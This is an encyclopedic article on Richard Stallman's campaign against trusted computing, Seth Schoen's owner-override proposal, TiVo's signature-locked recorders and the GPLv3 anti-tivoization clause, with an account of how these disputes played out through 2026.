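# Richard Stallman's "treacherous computing" campaign and free-software resistance to locked hardware

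## Trusted computing and Stallman's case against it, 2002 to 2005

In 2002 Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, gave trusted computing the name "treacherous computing". Trusted computing hardware holds keys its owner cannot read and uses them to record, prove or restrict what software the machine runs. Stallman objected that companies would use such hardware to enforce their own rules against its buyers. The movement repeated the objection in a campaign against copy restrictions and, in 2007, in a clause of its main software licence. Since 2025 a related dispute has developed over whether AI chips should prove their location or need a licence to keep operating.

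Stallman, an American programmer, launched the GNU Project in 1983 to write a complete free operating system, and founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) two years later. Users of free software may run, study, change and share it; "free" refers to freedom, not price. To protect those freedoms, Stallman devised copyleft, a licence condition requiring anyone who distributes a program or a modified version to pass on the same freedoms, along with the source code. The main copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose version 2 dates from 1991. Copyleft gives people a legal right to change a program, but that right can be worthless in practice if a machine is built not to run the changed version.

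### The industry plan

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group formed in 1999, set out to write a common standard for a security chip on the PC's motherboard. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who became the plan's best-known academic critic, described it in *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) as an initiative led by Intel. The chip became known as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and IBM was selling laptops with an early version by May 2002.

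Microsoft's plans for Palladium, a more ambitious project, became public that June. Palladium would add a protected layer to Windows and change the processor. In 2003 the alliance became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), and Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. Microsoft grouped the planned changes into four categories, which Schoen (2003) explained in *Trusted Computing* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties organisation. Memory curtaining stops programs, and even the operating system, from reading one another's protected memory. Secure input and output keeps spyware from accessing the keyboard and screen. Sealed storage ties encrypted data to particular software on a particular machine. Remote attestation, the main subject of the dispute, lets another party find out what software the machine is running.

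### How the mechanism works

The chip contains an endorsement key, a pair of linked numbers that it generates at random during manufacture. The public half can circulate freely. The private half never leaves the chip, as Safford explained in *Take Control of TCPA*, a tutorial for Linux programmers. The owner can disable the key but cannot read or change it.

The chip also has registers that hold a running fingerprint of whatever the computer has loaded. Switching on the machine resets them. Each stage of start-up then takes a measurement of the next stage before handing over to it, and the chip folds that measurement into a register:

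new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here || means joining two strings end to end, and H is a hash function, which reduces any input to a short string of fixed length (160 bits in the chips of the time). If the register starts at 0 and the firmware, boot loader and kernel have measurements m1, m2 and m3, the register's final value is H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3). Changing one byte of the boot loader changes m2 and therefore the final value. An altered boot loader cannot hide the change, because its measurement went into the register before it ran. Later software cannot restore the old value either, because it can only add measurements, and finding one that produces the old value is computationally infeasible. All this works only if the first piece of code, which starts the measuring, is genuine.

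To seal a secret, the chip encrypts it together with a required register value, and decrypts it only when the register holds that value again. For remote attestation, a distant server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the current register values, so nobody can replay an old answer. A certificate shows the server that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. For privacy, the chip signs with secondary keys, which an outside authority certifies after checking the endorsement key. The server can then identify exactly what software the machine has loaded, but as Schoen stressed, a hash only distinguishes one program from another and doesn't show whether either is any good.

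Suppose a laptop owner's normal software produces the value V, and she has sealed the key to her private files to V. An intruder replaces the kernel with one that copies her passwords. At the next start-up the register holds a different value, the files stay locked, and she learns that somebody has tampered with her machine. She removes the intruder's kernel and later installs one of her own, which lets her save a copy of any video she plays. The register again holds a value other than V. A film company's server requests an attestation before sending the key to a film, does not recognise the value, and withholds the key. The calculation is the same in both cases. She cannot report V instead, because only the chip can sign an attestation, and it signs only what its registers hold. She can decline to send an attestation, but then she cannot get the film.

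### Stallman's argument and its critics

Stallman (2002) began *Can you trust your computer?* by asking who a computer should take its orders from. He argued that if a proprietary program can rely on a key hidden from the computer's owner, its publisher can decide which other programs the owner may run, which documents she may open and where she may send them.

His most telling examples involved email from a boss. In one, the boss emails an order that an employee thinks is risky, and the message becomes unreadable after two weeks. When the plan backfires a month later, the employee cannot show that the decision was someone else's. In the other, the email sets out an illegal policy, such as shredding audit documents. In 2002 an employee could forward that email to a reporter, but under trusted computing the reporter's computer would not open it. Stallman also expected trusted computing to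 stop free word processors from reading Microsoft Word files. Free-software developers had worked out Word's file format by laborious experiment, and that method would fail if Word encrypted its files with keys held in hardware.

These were guesses about products that did not exist, but they had some basis. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) reported that Microsoft already destroyed its internal email after six months, following embarrassing disclosures in an antitrust case. He expected trusted computing to make this practice easy for every company on Microsoft's platforms. He also quoted Bill Gates as saying that the company had first thought about music, then realised that email and documents were far more interesting.

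David Safford, an IBM researcher writing in his own name, gave the sharpest technical reply. His *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) accused Anderson and two other critics of lumping together three separate things: the TCPA chip, Palladium, and DRM (technical restrictions on copying or using digital works, which Stallman calls "digital restrictions management"). Safford had tested the chip under Windows and Linux. He wrote that it only responds to requests and executes nothing, so it cannot stop a program from running. Its designers had not hardened it against an owner with physical access, which would be a strange omission in a device meant for DRM. The owner could also turn it off. IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, so nobody could yet use those keys to prove anything to a film company.

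Safford was right about the hardware then on sale, and Anderson revised his text. In the version Safford quoted, the chip took charge of start-up and checked components against an approved list. By August 2003 Anderson was calling the chip a passive monitor in the current design and had assigned the list checking to Microsoft's planned security kernel. The correction also weakens the warning in Stallman's essay that some versions of the scheme would prevent people from installing free operating systems. The TCPA specification did not require this, and Schoen, a critic of the plan, listed the belief among the common misconceptions. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the essay's postscript, where Stallman reported that Palladium would let existing operating systems and applications keep running. From this he inferred that Palladium's promise of protection against viruses was "evidently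 false". That was also an overstatement, because a virus could still run but could not read a key that never leaves the chip, or open data sealed to an untampered system.

None of this refutes the argument about keys, because the film company in the example needs only a passive chip. The refusal happens on the company's server. Safford's more general defence compared trusted computing to encryption, which governments had tried to restrict because terrorists might use it. He argued that trusted computing, too, was a tool that would make both good and bad applications more secure, though he thought DRM itself was "stupid". Stallman's comparison with the GNU Privacy Guard (GPG), a free encryption program, offers a reply. When someone sends you a document encrypted with GPG, you decrypt it and get an ordinary file that you can read, copy and forward. A treacherous-computing application would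 use encryption against the reader, showing you the words but keeping the file from you.

Stallman also warned buyers who found a program's restrictions acceptable that "the deal you think you are making won't stand still". Programs would download new rules over the internet, and publishers could tighten the terms once people depended on the software. Microsoft or the US government could order every computer to stop displaying a document it disliked, and even the document's author might lose access. Anderson explained how dependence would build up. A law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office has to install new software, retrain its staff and convert its files. Once it has received protected documents from a thousand clients, it also needs permission from each of them.

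Safford called the talk of revocation lists pure speculation, since no such list existed and anyone could build one with or without the chip. That is true, but it leaves out what the chip would change. Schoen pointed out that publishers could already write programs that spied on users, forced upgrades or refused to move files to a new machine. Owners could escape by altering the program or running it inside an emulator, a software imitation of a computer. Remote attestation would, for the first time, give a program reliable evidence that someone had done so, and owners might then be unable to get around rules changed after the sale.

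Stallman also holds that people can have the useful features without treacherous hardware. He makes this claim in an undated postscript to the current text of his essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, which also includes his 2015 and 2022 verdicts on the TPM. The version that circulated in October 2002 does not state the claim, though its comparison with GPG hints at it. In the postscript, he grants that supporters' claims about beneficial uses are often correct, "just not important".

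The claim holds up better for some features than for others. A key that the owner's own software cannot read is valuable to her, because a virus that takes over her computer can read whatever she can read through software. Sealed storage therefore needs a chip that keeps secrets, but not one that reports on the machine to strangers. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, described how to check a machine without such reports. The owner starts the machine from software she trusts and seals a secret to that state. If the machine can still unseal the secret later, that shows it is unchanged. The test is useful only to someone who trusts the owner, because only she can say what the secret stands for. This method rules out uses in which a remote party wants assurance about an owner it distrusts, which are roughly the uses Stallman wanted to eliminate.

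Stallman concluded that people must refuse trusted computing together. A bill before the US Congress, the CBDTPA, which he called the "Consume But Don't Try Programming Act", would have made support for the technology compulsory. The bill failed, but Stallman had argued that the pressure to accept the technology might be enormous even without a law. If the latest Word documents opened only on treacherous-computing machines, he argued, many people would switch, each treating it as a private choice. He asked readers to support the organisations campaigning against the plan, including the EFF, and to write to Intel, IBM and HP.

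Defenders answered that nobody had to use the feature. The blog Unlimited Freedom (2003) accepted that trusted computing might increase lock-in, but treated this as something for buyers to weigh rather than a reason to abandon the technology. It added that large-scale DRM would first need a universal, secure system for certifying keys, which nobody had built. Anderson agreed that owners could switch the chip off, but predicted that by 2008 the consequences of doing so might be "simply intolerable".

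Schoen gave the worry about pressure a firmer economic basis that did not depend on a conspiracy. His example was Samba, a free program that lets other systems exchange files with Windows machines. Its developers had worked out Microsoft's protocol without Microsoft having to do anything. If servers required attestations, someone on Microsoft's side would have to examine and approve each new version of Samba. The work of compatibility would shift from the people who want it to people with little reason to do it. The multiplayer game Netrek already showed the effect on a small scale. Its source code was open, but its servers accepted only officially approved copies of the program to prevent cheating, so players who changed the code could not use their versions to join a game.

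The industry's own safeguard looked weak by comparison. In draft principles, the TCG condemned coercing people into using the chip but allowed it where "completely appropriate", and suggested that a bank that did not insist on remote attestation might not stay solvent for long. Schoen replied that banks were not insisting on it and were still solvent.

### Owner override

Stallman wanted people to reject the hardware, while Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, wanted to change one function of it. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) included his first sketch of the idea in the same month as Stallman's essay, after a meeting at which people from TCPA and Intel asked how a redesign could favour users. The designs already had a way to detect whether a command came from a person at the machine or from software, and Schoen proposed to let that person overrule the machine's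 policies.

In its developed form, owner override would let a machine's owner, and nobody else, make the machine attest to software it is not running. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the owner, if physically present, could have the chip sign register values of her choice in place of the real ones.

In the laptop example, a signed V would then mean either that the machine is running the usual software or that its owner has chosen to report that it is. A network intruder could not press the key that proves physical presence, so the attestation would still reveal his altered kernel. The owner and anyone willing to take her word could still rely on the attestation. The film company could not, because it is trying to check the owner, who alone can produce a false V. Schoen said attestation would now detect whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge, rather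 than whether it had changed at all. A company that owns its employees' computers would hold the override and could still police them.

He acknowledged that under the proposal, game servers could not use attestation to keep out cheats, and scientific projects that farm out calculations to volunteers' computers could not be sure the results were genuine. He thought the proposal was well worth these drawbacks, and he recommended against adopting the technology until somebody fixed the problem, which in practice put him close to Stallman. Within a week, the computer scientist Ed Felten endorsed the proposal in *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), on his blog Freedom to Tinker. One reader asked why anyone needed the industry's permission, since people who modified game consoles would soon sell a part that did the same job. Another commenter replied that attacks on hardware cost far more than attacks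 on software, and that selling such a part might break US copyright law.

Schoen (2003) reported in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* that, by the end of 2003, none of the manufacturers had shown much interest in the override. Some had objected that a fraudster might talk an owner into using it against her own interests, and Schoen thought they were right. In the same message, he described a more serious flaw that he had found himself.

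Suppose a customer and her bank trust each other and both want to know whether her computer is clean, but an attacker has already corrupted it so that it connects to his machine when she tries to reach the bank. The bank asks for an attestation. Her chip correctly signs the corrupted values, but the attacker discards them. He also has a computer with a genuine chip, so he uses its override to sign the values of a clean system and sends those to the bank. The bank accepts them and opens a session with him. Without the override, his chip's attestation would have shown the software he was using for the attack. The bank can protect itself only by learning in advance, through a separate channel, which chip belongs to which customer. That is easy for a company's IT department but hard for a bank with millions of customers. Schoen thought the extra work was justified to have chips that nobody could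 turn against their owners, but his claim that the override would undermine none of the design's advertised benefits was no longer quite true.

Stallman later set out his own test in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, which does not mention owner override. He accepts a feature that checks programs for signatures, as long as the user fully controls the checking. He rejects any feature that lets other computers determine what software a machine is running. A TPM with owner override would probably pass on that point, since no outsider could be certain what the machine was running.

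### The LAFKON film

An animated short, *Trusted Computing*, by Benjamin Stephan and Lutz Vogel, brought the case against trusted computing to a wider public. CreativePro's *Winners Announced for 2007 Adobe Design Achievement Awards* lists the two at Augsburg University of Applied Sciences. People often date the film to 2004, but the studio's own page (LAFKON, 2005) dates it to 2005. Breitner's blog post *Short Movie on "Trusted" Computing*, dated 10 September 2005, is consistent with the studio's date, and there is no firm evidence for 2004.

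The film focuses on the word "trust" rather than on the cryptography. Netdiver's *2007 Adobe Design Achievement Awards winners review* describes it as questioning how the computer industry interprets the term. In the narration, trust is personal and mutual, and nobody can enforce it. An industry that builds machines to check on their owners does not trust them, the narration argues, so they have no reason to trust the industry. Schoen also objected to treating the owner as an adversary, but the film makes this a matter of how people should treat each other. Its argument is less exact than his because it gives no way to distinguish uses of the chip that serve the owner from those that do not. Breitner called the film "very suggestive" but thought it had a point.

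LAFKON lists three awards for the film, the audience award at Animago in 2006, a best-design award at Webcuts in Berlin the same year and the 2007 Adobe award for motion graphics, along with screenings from Stuttgart and Utrecht to Ankara and Taipei. In *Trusted Computing*, a notice for the animation site Cartoon Brew, Amidi found the film surprisingly effective for a non-technical viewer like himself. The campaign site Day Against DRM recommended it alongside Stallman's essay as an introduction to the subject. These awards and recommendations are evidence that people watched and used the film, but not that it changed public opinion.

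## TiVo's locked recorders and the GPLv3 clause, 2006 to 2007

TiVo, a Californian company, sold digital video recorders that ran Linux, the operating-system kernel that Linus Torvalds started and released under GPLv2. TiVo published the source code, as that licence requires, but the recorder would not work normally with a changed version. This lock was simpler than trusted computing, and it was already in people's homes while critics of trusted computing were arguing about products that nobody had built yet. Stallman used the word "tivoization" for shipping copyleft software in a device that blocks modified versions of it. The FSF spent a year and a half on a new licence, GPLv3, partly to forbid the practice.

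### How the recorder refuses changed software

The lock depends on a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can compute from a file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. TiVo applied for a patent on its method in July 2002, and *Cryptographically signed filesystem* (2008) describes the checks. Start-up code in read-only memory (ROM) computes a hash of the next piece of code on the disk and compares it with a stored value. If the two match, it checks the signature and runs the code only if the signature is genuine. If either check fails, the patented process disables the recorder. The signed code also lists the name and hash of every system file. The machine scans the disk against this list and replaces any altered file with a backup.

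Suppose an owner removes the part of the kernel that reports what she watches. Her version has a different hash, so TiVo's signature no longer matches it, and she cannot make a new signature without TiVo's private key. Editing the table does not help either, because the table is inside the signed code. TiVo can sign a new version and send it to her recorder whenever it likes. The recorder itself blocks her modified kernel, whereas with remote attestation a distant server would refuse it.

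Two accounts of TiVo's recorders agree that an owner who changed the kernel no longer had a working TiVo, but they differ on why. According to *Tivoisation explained*, by the FSF's European sister organisation, FSFE, models from the Series2 onwards would not start with a modified kernel. Bradley Kühn led the FSF's licence enforcement against TiVo from 2002. In *"Tivoization" & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL*, Kühn (2021) wrote that TiVo supplied the installation scripts his team asked for and that people did reinstall Linux, but that TiVo's own proprietary recording program then stopped working. He recalled this from the Series 3 of 2006, with rumours about some earlier models. He was writing long after the events, though he had checked TiVo's software himself at the time.

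The Free Software Foundation (FSF) complained that TiVo's locked recorders defeated the purpose of copyleft while complying with the terms of GPLv2. In its *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007), the FSF explained that distributors must supply source code so that people can rebuild a program, with changes if they like, and use it where the original ran. A lock that prevents this does the same harm as withholding the source. Stallman, quoted in Coding Horror's *Tivoization and the GPL*, accused manufacturers of "turning freedom number one into a sham", referring to the freedom to change a program.

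Free software gains developers because some of its users can program and publish their improvements. FSFE's more practical worry was that if a million people bought TiVos, free software would gain a million users but no new developers.

### Keys as source code

The first draft of GPLv3, from January 2006, addressed the lock by widening the definition of the source code that distributors must supply to include "any encryption or authorization codes necessary to install and/or execute" the program, perhaps in modified form. The modified program also had to work identically to the original in all circumstances, except where the modifications changed it. That April, Stallman told a conference in Brazil that manufacturers could still build hardware that required signatures, as long as they gave buyers the means to sign their own versions. LinuxDevices' *GPLv3 to mandate device hackability?* (2006)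 reported the speech and pointed out that the clause could be awkward for makers of voting machines, casino games and medical equipment, who may need to verify their software, and for makers of wireless devices, because US rules oblige them to stop users from changing the radio's power or frequency.

The second draft, released in July 2006, used the word "keys" instead of "codes" and reworded the requirement for how modified software must function, but still treated keys as source code. The draft applied to every kind of device, though FSFE guessed that fewer than ten manufacturers were using such locks.

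### The kernel developers object

Torvalds had objected early on, telling the kernel mailing list that it was "insane to require people to make their private signing keys available". He wrote that he would not make his own available and that the kernel would stay under version 2. Torvalds (2025), in *GPLv2 affirmation*, restated the principle behind his objection, that the kernel's licence covers the software but not the hardware beneath it or the programs running on top. Linux Journal's *The Pet Peevo with TiVo* made the same case from the buyer's side, arguing that she owns the box and may alter it, but that TiVo never put its hardware under the GPL and has no duty to help her.

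Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, judged that if the kernel's licence had required device makers to let users install modified versions, much of the industry built around Linux might have moved to something else and stopped supporting its development. He added that "a kernel that is not used provides no freedom at all". Nobody can test his claim about the industry, because the kernel never changed its licence, but it is a serious objection to the clause.

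The two sides disagreed about what the right to modify a program includes. Torvalds thought it was enough that people could study the code, change it and run it on other hardware. Stallman thought they should also be able to run their changed version on the machine they already owned. Kühn pointed out that the movement began with a demand of this kind. In Stallman's often-told story, he could not get the source code for a faulty printer at MIT, which he wanted to fix rather than build another. Code written for one recorder may also be of little use on other hardware. But the people who wrote the kernel could set whatever terms they liked for its use, and Torvalds did not want to require manufacturers to let modified versions run on their devices.

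Ten kernel maintainers published a joint statement dated 15 September 2006. Torvalds was not among them. Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues (2006), in *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3*, found media companies' use of DRM "deeply disturbing" but rejected the clause for several reasons:

- GPLv2 had no substantial problem that needed fixing.
- Linux had succeeded because contributors with competing aims could put it to any end use, and they regarded the clause as a restriction on end use.
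- Each attempt at the wording had caught harmless and beneficial uses of encryption.
- What counts as abuse of DRM is a political question, and contributors had assigned their copyrights to the FSF on the understanding that later licences would be similar in spirit.

They also objected to the draft's terms on patents and on optional extra restrictions. They predicted the "Balkanisation" of open-source software, in which distributors would have to keep separate versions of packages to get consistent licences. They could not foresee any version of GPLv3 that they would accept for the kernel.

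A poll followed a week later. *Results of an informal GPLv3 poll amongst kernel contributors* (Bottomley, 2006) listed 29 votes on a scale from −3 (would not want to use version 3) to +3 (would not want to use version 2). The mean and median were both −2.0, where −2 meant version 3 was "much worse". Torvalds voted −2.5. Twenty-three people voted −2 or lower, one voted 0, and nobody preferred the new draft.

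Torvalds (2006), replying under the same title, said the organisers had picked the most active kernel developers. In another message, *The GPL*, he called the cut-off arbitrary and said he thought two of those invited had not voted. The result is good evidence of what leading kernel developers felt, but weaker evidence about the clause, because voters were judging the whole draft and a −3 could mean either personal dislike or trouble with an employer. Andrew Tridgell (2006), posting as "tridge", asked how many of the voters had read the draft, since one had told him he hadn't. The draft they rejected also still treated keys as source code for every kind of device, which the final licence does not.

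The FSF replied on 25 September. eWeek's *FSF Clarifies Inaccurate Information About GPLv3* quotes its spokesman John Sullivan as saying that the foundation could not force anyone to leave GPLv2 and had written the earlier licences so that it would never have that power. He also denied that the draft restricted use. He had the stronger argument on that point, because the clause binds whoever distributes the program in a device, and a company may still lock its own computers. The clause does limit which products a manufacturer can build with GPLv3 software, and that may be what the developers meant.

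Sullivan's first point did not address the fear of Balkanisation, which arose because some projects might move to GPLv3 and others might not. Douglas (2006) complained on the FSFE mailing list, in *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*, that Sullivan's reply also did not address the vague wording.

### The third draft

The FSF rewrote the clause in its third draft, dated 28 March 2007. It removed keys from the definition of source code, noting that critics had called it inappropriate to equate the two, and made the requirement a condition on distributing compiled programs. It also admitted that the old technical definition had been needlessly complex. It introduced the term "Installation Information" for whatever a person needs to install and run a modified version.

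The other change was to limit the duty to "User Products", roughly household and consumer goods. The FSF still held that technical barriers to modification are wrong everywhere, but gave practical reasons for the limit. It said that most, if not all, of the locked devices running GPL software were consumer electronics, and that individual buyers had too little market power to refuse the locks. Some companies and governments had also told the FSF that they preferred certain systems to be outside their own control. The argument about market power is weaker than it looks, because a small firm buying one server can hardly bargain better than a household. In the licence's preamble, the FSF promised to extend the rule in later versions if the problem spread to other fields.

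### What the final licence requires

The FSF published GPLv3 on 29 June 2007. Under section 6, a distributor must supply Installation Information when three conditions hold together:

1. The compiled program comes in a User Product, with one, or specifically for use in one.
2. The recipient gets the right to possess and use the product, permanently or for a fixed term.
3. The distributor or some third party can still install modified software on it.

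A User Product is either a consumer product, meaning tangible personal property "normally used for personal, family, or household purposes", or anything designed or sold for incorporation into a dwelling. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) copied the definition of a consumer product from a 1970s US warranty law because courts had read it generously for decades. It added products for dwellings because those courts classified building components differently depending on how people bought them. Readers outside the United States objected to the reference to a US statute, so the FSF replaced it with three rules, explained in its *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007). Doubtful cases count as consumer products. Classification depends on how that class of product is typically used, not on the buyer's status, so a manufacturer cannot exempt a product merely by labelling it "for professionals".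 Substantial business use makes no difference unless it is the only significant use.

The condition about possession covers sales, long leases and purchases by instalment. It leaves out someone who uses an internet kiosk for ten minutes.

The installation information a distributor must provide depends on the hardware. The *GNU General Public License (GPL3)* defines this information as "any methods, procedures, authorization keys, or other information required" to install and run modified versions. According to the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*, instructions may be enough, and a distributor must disclose a key only if the owner needs it to change GPL software on that device. A manufacturer can therefore keep its own signing key secret by letting owners add theirs or turn off the signature check. This answers much of Torvalds's complaint about private keys, but not his objection to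 the licence setting terms for hardware.

The information must also ensure that nothing prevents or interferes with the "continued functioning of the modified object code" solely because somebody modified it. It is disputed whether these words forbid what TiVo did. *Safely Copylefted Cars*, an earlier talk by Kühn and Webster, argued that they protect only the GPLv3 program, not the proprietary programs beside it. A carmaker could let an owner unlock the dashboard computer and then prevent the car from starting. Kühn and Webster reported that Stallman agreed TiVo's method would comply. Yet Kühn's later essay quotes a 2012 email in which Stallman said that the neighbouring proprietary software must work too: "Absolutely. And I wrote it specifically to do that!" The text favours the narrower reading, since it mentions only the modified code. If that reading and Kühn's memory of the recorders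 are both right, GPLv3 does not forbid what TiVo did.

The third condition exempts software that nobody can replace, such as a program burned into ROM. The FSF objected to a manufacturer keeping the ability to change the software while denying it to the buyer, not to devices that nobody could change. Oddly, a manufacturer can therefore comply by giving up its own ability to send updates, which leaves the owner no freer and without security fixes.

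Distributors do not have to provide support, warranty or updates for a modified program, or for the product containing it. A network operator may also deny access to a modified device, but only if the modification itself "materially and adversely affects the operation of the network" or breaks its rules and protocols for communication. The FSF kept the wording on rules and protocols general to leave room for reasonable policies. It did not settle whether an operator could admit only approved software and enforce that rule by remote attestation.

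Section 3 addresses laws in many countries that forbid people to circumvent technical protection measures, even on machines they own. It declares that no GPLv3 program counts as part of an effective measure under such laws. Distributors also waive any legal power to forbid circumvention that people carry out by using their GPLv3 rights in the program. Anyone may still write DRM with GPLv3 code, but others may write and share software that breaks it. The waiver binds only those who distribute the program, so an owner would have to rely on the declaration against a film studio that never distributed it.

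### A recorder and a server

A hypothetical company sells two machines, a home video recorder and a server for corporate data centres. Both have the same GPLv3 operating system and signature check, and the company can update both remotely.

People normally use recorders at home, so the first machine is a User Product. The buyer owns it outright, and the company can still install new software, so all three conditions hold. Along with the source code, the company must supply a key, a way to add one or a way to turn off the check. It need not repair the buyer's modified system, but it cannot cut her off from its programme listings merely because it doesn't recognise her kernel. A hotel that buys two hundred of the same recorders has the same rights, because the rule depends on the type of product.

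The server fails the first condition because people don't normally use such machines at home or build them into houses. A bank that buys one gets the source code and may change it, but the company can keep the key, so the bank has to negotiate for it. An enthusiast who buys the same server second-hand for her basement is in the same position. The bank does have one protection, because Section 3 is not limited to User Products. If the bank's engineers find their own way past the check to run a modified version, the company can't use anti-circumvention law against them because it has waived that power.

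An ordinary desktop computer would count as a consumer product, like TiVo's recorder. The FSF cited a US case about the TRS-80, an early microcomputer. The court held that it was a consumer product, even though its maker had designed and advertised it for buyers including small businesses and schools, and had only recently promoted it for the home.

### TiVo's warning to investors

TiVo told its investors that GPLv3 was a risk. In its annual report for the year to January 2007, TiVo described the draft as a "more restrictive version" of the GPL. It warned that if the new version was widely adopted, TiVo might be unable to use future improvements to GNU/Linux, and its business could suffer. A year later, after the licence had been published, TiVo's *Form 10-K* repeated the warning but made it conditional on a broad reading of the terms and on wide adoption "among the Linux developer community".

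TiVo's warning about the clause appeared in a list of risks that also included an earthquake in California. Such lists are long and cautious, so the warning shows that the company's lawyers thought the clause could apply to its recorders, not that they expected it to. Much depended on whether Linux moved to GPLv3, because the clause could not apply to the kernel in TiVo's recorders while Linux stayed under GPLv2. In June 2007, LinuxDevices' *TiVo frets over GPLv3, Torvalds still unconvinced* (2007) reported that the final draft had not won Torvalds over.

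## How the warnings and the clause fared, 2007 to 2026

Most of what Stallman feared in 2002 did not happen on the PC, the machine he was writing about. Some of it happened on phones, and companies did much of the rest with ordinary software and servers, without a security chip.

Stallman's warning about word processors did not come true. Microsoft made a documented file format the default in Office 2007, and free programs such as LibreOffice can open it. Microsoft did build limits on forwarding and printing email into Office 2003, and Google added similar limits and expiry dates to Gmail in 2018. But both companies enforce these limits through their own software and servers, and most email is still sent without them. An employee who receives an incriminating order in a restricted email can photograph the screen.

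Stallman also warned of "1984-style retroactive erasure" of documents. The closest case came in 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the publisher selling them did not hold the rights. Amazon refunded the buyers, and its chief executive apologised. Amazon needed only remote control of the devices, not attestation, and no government was involved.

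Stallman correctly predicted that film companies would insist on DRM and that people would still make and share unencrypted copies. He also warned that some systems would require the operating system's developer to authorise every program. Apple has done roughly this on the iPhone since it opened its App Store in 2008, using signature checks on the phone.

### Stallman's two revisions

In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a basis for enforcing DRM through remote attestation. He wrote that companies were using other methods and that the chip's only current uses were innocent, such as checking whether somebody had secretly changed a computer's system. He concluded that the chips then on sale were not dangerous and that free software could support them. But he considered the locks in phones, cars, televisions and some PCs with ARM processors (the type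 used in most phones) "fully as bad as we expected".

He attributed the TPM's failure to unspecified "practical reasons". One likely reason is the variety of PCs. A film company would need a list of acceptable register values for machines from many manufacturers, and would have to revise it after every update. It would also need the key-certification system that nobody had built by 2003.

In 2022 Stallman added that TPM 2, the newer version of the chip, "really does support remote attestation" and could support DRM, and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real". His example was from Android phones, which use different security hardware. Google's SafetyNet service, now part of its Play Integrity API, checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android. As a result, some bank apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified Android that leaves out some of the usual nonfree software.

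Suppose a customer installs GrapheneOS and opens her bank's app, which uses a Google service to check the phone. The phone sends an attestation, and Google checks whether it has approved the operating system. It has not approved GrapheneOS, so the bank receives an unfavourable verdict and its app may not work. The verdict does not show that her phone is less secure than one with official software, which may have had no security updates for years. Banks can still accept GrapheneOS, because Android's hardware can also report which key signed the operating system, and the GrapheneOS project publishes instructions for recognising its keys. But each bank has to choose to do this for a small number of customers. Schoen had predicted the same problem for Samba in 2003.

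Unlike the PC industry, Google had a manageable list of approved systems and controlled the service that checks them. The 2022 postscript is therefore more convincing about phones than about PCs. In it, Stallman states that TPM 2 can support DRM but names no company using it that way. On PCs, a more visible use has been keeping cheats out of games, which Schoen had accepted as a real benefit of attestation. Since 2021 the game Valorant has required TPM 2 and Secure Boot, a signature check at start-up, on Windows 11.

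### What the campaign may have changed

Palladium never shipped in the form Microsoft had announced. In 2004 Microsoft said it was revising the design because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs to benefit from it. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, kept little of the plan beyond BitLocker, a disk-encryption feature that can use a TPM to help store its keys. Bad publicity may have made the rest easier to drop, but Microsoft's explanation is plausible on its own, and nobody has shown that the protests were decisive.

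The privacy changes in the TPM are more clearly linked to criticism. In the original design, the outside authority that certified a chip's secondary keys could have recorded which chip each key came from. Version 1.2 of the specification, published in 2003, added direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. This addressed the privacy complaint but not Stallman's complaint about control, and the industry never adopted Schoen's owner override.

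The dispute over Secure Boot is the campaign's best candidate for a success. Secure Boot firmware blocks any boot loader that lacks a signature from a trusted key, much as TiVo's recorders did. In September 2011, after a Linux developer warned that Windows 8 machines might not start other operating systems, Microsoft replied that PC manufacturers would decide how to offer the feature. The FSF then collected signatures for a public statement against what it called "restricted boot". In December, Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required manufacturers to let owners of ordinary PCs switch the check off. The same rules forbade this on ARM devices, such as Microsoft's Surface RT tablet.

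The order of events fits the idea that pressure worked, but does not prove it. Microsoft also had business customers who wanted to run Linux or older versions of Windows on new PCs, and its dominance of the PC market exposed it to competition law. It had neither problem with ARM tablets, a market it was just entering, and the campaign won nothing there. Microsoft dropped the PC rule with Windows 10 in 2015, leaving manufacturers to decide whether to let users turn Secure Boot off. The main Linux distributions start on most PCs with Secure Boot on, but usually through a small Microsoft-signed loader.

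### Who adopted GPLv3, and who avoided it

The clause against tivoization can only affect programs whose developers adopt GPLv3. The FSF adopted it for its own programs, including the GCC compiler and Bash, which reads typed commands on many systems, and Samba's developers adopted it too. The Linux kernel stayed on GPLv2, so the clause does not cover the most important program in most locked devices.

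Some manufacturers then avoided programs that had moved to GPLv3. Apple kept Bash 3.2, the last series under GPLv2, as the default on its Macs for a decade after version 4 came out. In 2019 it switched the default to zsh, which has a permissive licence. It had already replaced Samba with its own software in 2011. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that Apple was avoiding GPLv3. The clause on locked hardware is one possible reason, and the licence's patent terms are another. The Yocto Project, whose tools many manufacturers use to build Linux for their devices, offers a setting that excludes GPLv3 packages. For some years it also maintained a collection of versions that predated the change of licence.

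The televisions in a lawsuit against the manufacturer Vizio offer similar evidence. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, the complaint lists Bash, tar and other GNU programs in Vizio's software as covered by GPLv2. The FSF had moved all of them to GPLv3 by 2009. If the complaint describes them correctly, televisions that the plaintiff bought in 2018 and 2021 contained Bash from a release series then about a decade old.

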